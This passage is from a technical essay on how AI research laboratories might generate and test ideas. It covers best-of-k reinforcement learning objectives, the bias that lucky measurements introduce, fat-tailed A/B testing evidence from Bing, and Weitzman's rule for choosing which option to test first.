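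TTT-Discover trains on one problem, keeps the best solution and doesn't need the trained model afterward, so it doesn't learn general research judgment. Scoring solutions is also cheap, and for the mathematics problems it is exact. Computing for the model cost about $500 per run. For research on language-model training, Lin and colleagues priced the same number of experiments, 25,600, at more than $16 million.

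The method also needs rewards that reflect partial progress, and its developers name sparse and right-or-wrong rewards as the main unsolved problem. A slightly faster program is a useful starting point for the next attempt, but a bold idea that earns no reward until it works gives the method no intermediate steps to build on.

### How much harder learning becomes

Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, studied the cost of learning under a best-of-k objective, writing $K$ for the number of attempts. They prove that in the worst case a learner needs on the order of

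$$\frac{K\,S\,A\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples to get within ε of the best achievable value, except with probability δ. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps per attempt. Setting $K=1$ gives the known figure for average reward, so learning is $K$ times more demanding. For small ε, they also give an algorithm that needs no more than this, up to logarithmic factors, when the environment's rules don't change from step to step.

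The factor of $K$ comes from rare successes. Suppose two options each succeed with probability about $1/K$, and one is better by a small amount Δ. Choosing the worse option $K$ times lowers the chance of at least one success by roughly $K\Delta$, so the learner has to detect a difference as small as $\varepsilon/K$. Telling success rates $p$ and $p+\Delta$ apart takes about $p/\Delta^2$ samples, which is

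$$\frac{1/K}{(\varepsilon/K)^2}=\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $K=100$ and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 samples, compared with about 100 for average reward. The earlier problem of estimating a 1% success rate to within a tenth of its value is nearly the same, so it needed a similar number of trials, 9,900.

The result compares worst cases at the same absolute error, so not every best-of-100 training run needs 100 times as many experiments. The theory assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the learner can sample any action in any state. It therefore leaves out heavy tails and the difficulty of reaching promising states, both of which would probably make learning harder.

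Poiani and colleagues also show that a model does better if it can use the results of its earlier attempts. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 90%, a risky one gives 1 with probability 25%, and there are two attempts. The best fixed plan is to try one of each, which has an expected maximum reward of 0.5875. A model that tries the safe action first, then the risky one if the first attempt succeeded or the safe one again if it failed, gets 0.6075. After a success, a failed risky attempt can't lower the maximum. In some problems the gain approaches 24% or more as $K$ grows. The model needs only its current state, the best result so far and the running total of its current attempt.

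Ordinary group training doesn't use this advantage because the model makes each attempt without seeing the others in the group. A laboratory can use it by securing one dependable improvement before trying bold ideas.

### Measured gains on reasoning problems

Most tests of these objectives use mathematics problems with right-or-wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues trained five language models with the entropic objective. Compared with GRPO, this raised success within 32 attempts by about four percentage points on average, while single-attempt success stayed about the same or improved. On one model, 8% of the problems that the GRPO-trained version never solved in 1,024 attempts became solvable some of the time, and 3% moved the other way. But two of the models still solved more problems before training than after when given many attempts.

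Jiang and colleagues also compared their method with earlier ones that aim directly at pass@k. The earlier methods did about as well with 32 attempts but tended to do worse with one. A method by Walder and Karkhanis did particularly poorly, apparently because its advantages were always positive. Without any penalty for bad answers, the model quickly settled on a few answers.

Parmas and colleagues found that it can help to train on the average of the best two of four attempts, which is less noisy than the single best. Success within 256 attempts was 9.2 points higher than with GRPO on one model and 2.2 points higher on another. Single-attempt success was 5.7 and 1.8 points higher, respectively, than with training on the single best of four. Raising the group size in the objective from four to six lowered single-attempt success somewhat but raised success over many attempts.

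If $f$ is the chance that an attempt at a problem fails, average-reward training minimises the mean of $f$ over problems, and pass@k training minimises the mean of $f^k$. In *Beyond the Mean*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) minimise the sum of these means for $k$ from 1 to $T$. This is equivalent to minimising the expected number of attempts until the first success, with the count capped at $T+1$.

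With $T=4$, average accuracy was 0.8 points higher than with GRPO on a small model and 2.6 points higher on a larger one. On the larger model, success within 16 attempts rose from 62.2% to 66.2%. Larger values of $T$ did considerably worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise in estimating high powers of $f$ from only eight attempts per problem. They tested each model every 20 training steps and reported its best average, so luck could account for some of the 0.8-point gain.

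These gains are modest, and they provide little evidence about heavy tails because every correct answer is worth the same. They do support the idea that changing the objective can reduce the narrowing that average-reward training causes.

### A risk-averse method that also explores

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, report that the opposite approach works too. They group several questions into a bundle and score it by the number of correct answers. Their risk-averse objective gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and ignores differences among the highest. They report higher success than GRPO with one attempt and with many, and argue that risk-averse updates keep a model's answers more varied.

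Their argument concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. For a small update, entropy changes by

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi,\,A),$$

where η is the step size, π the probability of an answer and $A$ its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the answers a model already favours are also the ones with high advantages. Bundles above the cut-off get no additional credit for scoring higher, so the update has less reason to make the model more confident on questions it already answers well.

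Both results can hold because "risk" refers to different things. Jiang and colleagues consider the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question and favour the best attempts. Ren and colleagues consider the spread of scores across bundles of questions and favour the worst-scoring bundles, which tend to contain the hardest questions. Both methods therefore shift training towards hard questions. With β = 2 and 16 attempts per question, for example, Jiang and colleagues' objective gives a question answered correctly once about five times the total weight of a question answered correctly 15 times. Average-reward training without GRPO's division would weight the two questions equally.

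The agreement wouldn't carry over to ideas for a single research problem, where the low end of the distribution consists of failed ideas and the high end contains the breakthroughs. An objective based on the worst half of the payoffs would value the bold idea at 0 and the safe idea at 1, even if the bold idea were worth a million when it succeeded.

### Lucky measurements

The main objection to rewarding the maximum is that it also rewards luck. Suppose 100 ideas are all worthless, but each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best of them will appear to be worth about 2.5, and the best of 25,600 about 4.1. If another kind of idea is equally worthless but has results twice as noisy, the best of 100 will appear to be worth about 5. Training for the maximum would then teach the model to propose ideas with erratic results, such as unstable training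 runs. An average-reward objective doesn't have this bias, because the errors cancel out.

Luck can also distort the choice of starting points. A rule like the one in TTT-Discover scores a solution by its best descendant, so a single lucky measurement could lead to many more attempts at an unpromising line of work.

One remedy is to test the winners again. In the example with 100 worthless ideas, the apparent winner's second measurement averages zero, and the check takes only one more experiment. But the laboratory has to replace the old measurement with the new one, and choosing the best of several new results inflates the score again. If it retests the top ten and reports the best new result, that result will still average about 1.5. It can avoid this by choosing the winner from one set of measurements and scoring it with another.

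Retesting suits heavy-tailed payoffs better than the robust estimators described earlier, which shrink or discard an extreme result without checking it. A real hundredfold gain will stand out again in a second test. Gains about as small as the noise take many repetitions to confirm.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made several checks of this kind. They chose their contest programs using local test cases and then submitted them to the official tests. They evaluated the cell-data method on two datasets it hadn't trained on. They also timed the matrix programs ten times each on two types of processor, and the lead over the best human entry was far larger than the variation between timings.

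On a second programming task, MLA-Decode, however, none of the candidate programs was faster than the top human entry by a statistically significant margin. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed the programs on three machines with the same type of processor, and a different program was fastest on each. If they had used only one machine, they could easily have mistaken a quirk of that machine for a better program.

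Repeating the same test can't expose a weakness in the test. The organisers of the matrix-program contest confirmed that the winning program met the rules, but they warned that its use of 16-bit numbers could cause numerical instability in full workloads. Checking for this would require a different test that runs the program inside a complete model.

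## How many ideas to test, and how thoroughly

A laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between testing many ideas roughly and testing a few thoroughly, because every experiment that rechecks a winner could have tested a new idea instead. Economists who studied A/B tests at internet companies found that the better choice depends on how heavy the tail of payoffs is.

### Dividing a fixed amount of data

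In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo and colleagues consider a company with a list of ideas and a fixed number of users to test them on. An idea's quality is the change it would make to the product, which can be negative. The company doesn't know any one idea's quality, but knows how quality is distributed across ideas. A test with $n$ users measures quality with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The company runs all its tests at once, then adopts every idea whose posterior mean (the estimate after shrinkage) is positive. Its payoff is the total quality of the ideas it adopts.

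The value of a test, $f(n)$, is the amount it adds to the expected payoff. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, an early draft of the same work, prove how this value grows when tests are small. They assume that quality has power-law tails with an index α above 1, that gains from different ideas add up, and that a test costs nothing apart from the users. They also assume that the average idea makes the product worse, so the company would adopt nothing without a test. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the result is

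$$f(n)\propto n^{(\alpha-1)/2}.$$

At α = 3, the exponent is 1, and doubling the size of a small test doubles its value. When α is below 3, the first few users in a test add the most value, so the company should test every idea a little. When α is above 3, a very small test is almost worthless, so a company with little data should use all of it to test a few ideas.

Suppose the company tests 16 times as many ideas, equally good on average, with a sixteenth of the data each. The total value changes by a factor of

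$$16\times 16^{-(\alpha-1)/2}=16^{(3-\alpha)/2}.$$

At α = 1.5 the value is 8 times as large, while at α = 4 it falls to a quarter.

### Why the dividing line is three

Azevedo and colleagues give a short argument for the exponent. Suppose a company adopts only ideas that measure at least five standard errors above the mean. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true quality is more than seven standard errors above the mean. With a power-law tail, the value of those ideas is proportional to

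$$\int_{7\sigma/\sqrt{n}}^{\infty}\delta\cdot\delta^{-(\alpha+1)}\,d\delta=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\left(\frac{7\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)},$$

where δ is the true quality. The right-hand side grows as $n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$. A larger test lowers the cut-off and catches smaller successes, but when the tail is heavy, most of the value lies in the successes that a small test would already have caught.

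With thin tails, a small test rarely produces a result strong enough to change the decision. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact formula for the value of a test when idea quality is normally distributed, and applies it to a company with 1,000 shops or other business units. The average idea lowers revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across ideas, and the measurement error is 30 points divided by the square root of the number of units tested. Under the formula, testing one idea on 80 units adds about 0.23% to expected revenue. Using the same 80 units to test 16 ideas on five units each adds about 0.017% in total, less than a tenth as much.

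This result depends on the assumption that the average idea is harmful. If the average were exactly zero, even the smallest test could change the decision, and with normally distributed quality the value of a small test would grow as $\sqrt{n}$. Splitting the data among 16 times as many ideas would quadruple the total value despite the thin tail. A negative average seems realistic for AI research when the alternative is to keep the existing code. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, the average proposal scored below the baseline even after training.

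Whether the tail is a true power law may not matter much. The exact condition concerns the third moment of quality, which is finite for every lognormal, so for extremely small tests a lognormal leads to the same choice as a thin tail. But the local tail index of the lognormal with σ = 2 stays below 3 until payoffs become rarer than one in a hundred million, so a laboratory with such payoffs should still test many ideas at any realistic test size.

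The tail hardly matters in very large tests. Azevedo and colleagues show that the value of each additional user falls as $1/n^2$, because the extra data mostly help decide on ideas that make almost no difference.

### Evidence from Bing

Azevedo and colleagues measured the tail using tests on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For the 2018 draft, they started with 1,505 experiments and dropped some that had engineering or design problems, leaving 1,466 in the summary of results. The average test had about 20 million users. The main measure was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for.

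Half of the measured changes in the success rate fell within a range 0.036 percentage points wide, but the largest was a gain of 1.525%. The average change was only about 0.001%, so the largest gain was roughly equal to the net total of all 1,466 results. Azevedo and colleagues fitted a distribution that allows for measurement error and estimated a tail index of 1.15, which under the theorem favours testing many ideas.

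Far fewer than 20 million users would have been enough to detect the largest gain, 1.525%. Based on the average standard error of 0.029%, that gain would have been five standard errors above zero with only about 175,000 users. A gain of 0.1%, which Bing's engineers also consider valuable, would have needed about 40 million to reach the same threshold.

According to the fitted model, a test with 1 million users captures 75% of the value of one with 20 million. If Bing had 20 times as many ideas of equal quality, it could therefore get about 15 times the value from the same users. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that a more realistic change, testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users, would raise the total gain by 18.49%. In some parts of Bing, about a fifth of developed ideas failed a screening before the A/B test, and preliminary data suggested that the screening predicted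 results poorly. Bing could have found extra ideas to test by dropping the screening.

As quoted in the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, a later working paper gives a smaller gain of 17.05% and estimates that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.3 would give the top 2% only about 41%. Bing's gains can be more concentrated because most of its ideas have effects close to zero.

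Faulty experiments are the main threat to the tail estimate. If true effects followed a normal distribution but a few broken tests produced huge results, the data would appear to have a heavy tail. Azevedo and colleagues removed every test that showed signs of trouble, though they may have missed some faults. They also warn against applying the Bing estimate to other products.

The estimated tail index also depends on the measure. The three other short-term measures had estimated indices between 0.84 and 1.32, while two measures of long-term use, which the engineers consider more important, had indices of about 4 and 3.8. The results for long-term use varied no more than measurement error alone would make them vary, so they provide little evidence about the tail, although the indices taken literally favour a few large tests. Ideas with a huge effect on a short-term score may still matter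 much less in the long run.

### An undervalued idea

The best-known Bing experiment tested an idea that managers had ranked low. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding text from the line below. Nobody tried the idea for more than six months, until a developer did so because the code was easy to write. Within hours, an automatic alert flagged suspiciously high revenue. Such alerts usually mean a bug, but this gain was real. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that the change was the best revenue idea in Bing's history and raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

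Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) write in *Introduction and Motivation* that Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period. They also write that Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year and that a simple change brings such a large improvement only once every few years.

The case shows that a small test can catch a large success that experienced people missed. People tell the story because it is so extreme, so it doesn't show how often they miss one. Kohavi and Thomke report that Bing made dozens of revenue-related changes each month, which together raised revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year. The best idea in Bing's history was therefore worth about as much as one ordinary year of improvements. They also report that Microsoft spent more than $25 million connecting Bing to social media, with negligible effect. A cheap early test might have been especially useful there,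 if one had been possible.

### More breakthroughs, noisier labels

Azevedo and colleagues count only the value of adopted ideas, but a laboratory that trains a judge also uses the results as labels, which can help it choose later ideas. Testing more ideas gives the judge more breakthroughs to learn from but makes each result noisier.

When the judge learns from the measured payoffs themselves, this trade-off favours more ideas. Suppose a laboratory divides a total amount of data $N$ equally among $I$ ideas of the same kind, whose true payoffs have variance $\tau^2$. The variance of their average measured payoff is

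$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/I}\right)=\frac{\tau^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The first term shrinks as more ideas share the data, while the second, which comes from measurement error, stays the same. So if errors average to zero and tests have no fixed costs, testing more ideas gives a better estimate of what that kind of idea is worth, even when α is above 3.

Suppose a full test of the bold idea, which has a mean of 2 and a variance of 396, has a standard error of 1. A thousand full tests estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.63. Dividing the same amount of testing into 16,000 smaller tests makes the error of each test four times as large, but reduces the standard error of the mean to 0.16.

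Labels such as "breakthrough" are more sensitive to measurement noise. Suppose that 1% of ideas are breakthroughs, the rest are worth nothing, and the laboratory labels an idea a breakthrough if its measured value is at least 3.5 standard errors above zero. The table gives the expected number of correct and false labels, with the total amount of data held fixed.

| True size of a breakthrough, in standard errors of a full test | 1,000 full tests: correct, false | 16,000 small tests: correct, false |
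|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10, 0.2 | 149, 4 |
| 6 | 10, 0.2 | 4, 4 |

When breakthroughs are very large, small tests yield 15 times as many correct labels and hardly any false ones. The laboratory could retest all 153 apparent breakthroughs at full size with about 15% more data. But small tests miss nearly all the breakthroughs when these are only moderately large, and half the labels are false. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 standard errors would catch 80 of the 160 breakthroughs but add more than 1,000 false positives, and retesting them all would take more data than the original experiments did.

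Pairwise labels have a similar weakness. If two ideas differ by two standard errors of a full test, full tests put them in the wrong order about 8% of the time, and tests a sixteenth the size do so 36% of the time. Small tests are therefore more suitable for a judge that needs to recognise very large successes than for one that has to rank ordinary ideas.

False labels are common. Berman and Van den Bulte (2021), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, studied 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimated that about 70% of the tested effects were truly zero and that roughly a third of the results significant at the 10% level were false. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, add that significance tests ignore the size of an effect. A judge can partly avoid both problems by training on shrunken estimates of the payoff instead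 of win-or-lose labels.

### Where AI research differs

Someone has to implement a research idea before anyone can test it, and that cost stays the same however short the experiment is. Let $F$ be the cost of implementing an idea and $n$ the cost of testing it, in the same units. A budget $B$ then covers $B/(F+n)$ ideas. If the value of a small test grows as before, the total value is proportional to

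$$\frac{n^{(\alpha-1)/2}}{F+n},$$

which for α below 3 is highest when

$$n=\frac{\alpha-1}{3-\alpha}\,F.$$

The laboratory should spend a third as much on testing an idea as on implementing it if α = 1.5, and three times as much if α = 2.5. The experiments that Lin and colleagues priced cost about $630 each, which would be the right amount at α = 1.5 if an implementation cost about $1,900. An implementation that takes a researcher a hundred hours costs more than that and would justify a larger test. If a coding agent can do the work for much less, the laboratory should test more ideas with smaller experiments.

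Bing's fixed costs seem to have been too low to change the conclusion. The working paper quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing* estimates that testing more ideas would pay even if each experiment had a fixed cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Bing could justify that cost because it applies each improvement to an enormous number of searches, but few laboratories could.

A bigger difference is that small research experiments can be biased. A test on a random sample of 100,000 Bing users measures the same effect as a test on 20 million, only less precisely. But an idea may help a language model trained with a sixteenth of the compute more or less than it would help the full-sized one. Testing more ideas doesn't remove this error and may make it worse, because the laboratory has more chances to find an idea that works only at small scale.

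If an idea's gain grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's seems to, testing it with a sixteenth of the compute would reduce the measured gain by a factor of about 2.2. An idea that halves the compute needed at full scale would then appear slightly harmful in the small test, with a gain of 0.92×, while a 352× idea would still stand out. A laboratory could run some ideas at several sizes to look for gains that grow with scale, but that leaves less money for new ideas.

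Research measurements can also have heavy-tailed errors. At Bing, averages over millions of users have nearly normal errors, so a result seven standard errors above the mean is almost certainly real. A result from a few training runs is less certain, because one unstable run can produce an extreme score. If errors are as heavy-tailed as the payoffs, an outlier may well be a measurement error, and the argument for adopting ideas after small tests no longer holds without retesting.

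The extra ideas may also be worse than the first ones. A language model can easily write thousands of proposals, but many may be near-duplicates, as they were by the end of training in Si and colleagues' experiments. Testing the same idea again gives a more precise estimate of its value but no new chance of a breakthrough.

### Which idea to test first

Azevedo and colleagues assume that a company can adopt every good idea and has to plan all its tests in advance. Neither is true for a laboratory that needs a single optimizer and can test candidates one at a time. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman solved a problem of this kind, in which each option has a known distribution of payoffs and a cost of finding out its actual payoff. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best option found so far.

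Weitzman's rule gives each option a reservation value $z$, defined by

$$c=E[\max(X-z,\,0)],$$

where $c$ is the cost of the test and $X$ the payoff. If the searcher already had an option worth $z$, the expected improvement from testing this one would exactly equal the cost. The best strategy is to test the option with the highest reservation value first and to stop once the best payoff found is higher than every remaining reservation value.

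Suppose a conventional optimizer is certain to be worth 10. An unusual one is worth 40 with probability 20% and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 8. Testing either uses resources worth 2. The reservation value of the conventional optimizer is 10 − 2 = 8. For the unusual one, the reservation value z satisfies 0.2(40 − z) = 2, so z = 30. The laboratory should therefore test the unusual optimizer first, even though it has the lower mean.

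If the unusual optimizer works, the laboratory stops and saves the cost of the second test. If it fails, the conventional one is still available. The expected net payoff is

$$-2+0.2\times 40+0.8\times(10-2)=12.4.$$

Testing the conventional optimizer first and then the unusual one gives 12.0, and testing only the conventional one gives 8. Most of the benefit therefore comes from testing the unusual optimizer at all, and the order adds only a little.

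When payoffs are heavy-tailed, the reservation value (the payoff at which the laboratory should stop searching) is very sensitive to the cost of a test, $c$. For Pareto payoffs it is proportional to $c^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$, as long as it exceeds the minimum payoff. At α = 1.5, halving the cost of a test quadruples the reservation value. Cheaper tests can therefore justify a much longer search.

The rule requires a precise test and a known distribution of payoffs, and that distribution is especially hard to know for bold ideas. The rule also assumes that options are independent, so the result of testing one gives no information about the others. But in research, the failure of one unusual optimizer may be a reason to expect less of similar ones. A judge may also learn something from the failure that helps with later choices, which gives a laboratory a further reason to test ideas it knows little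 about.
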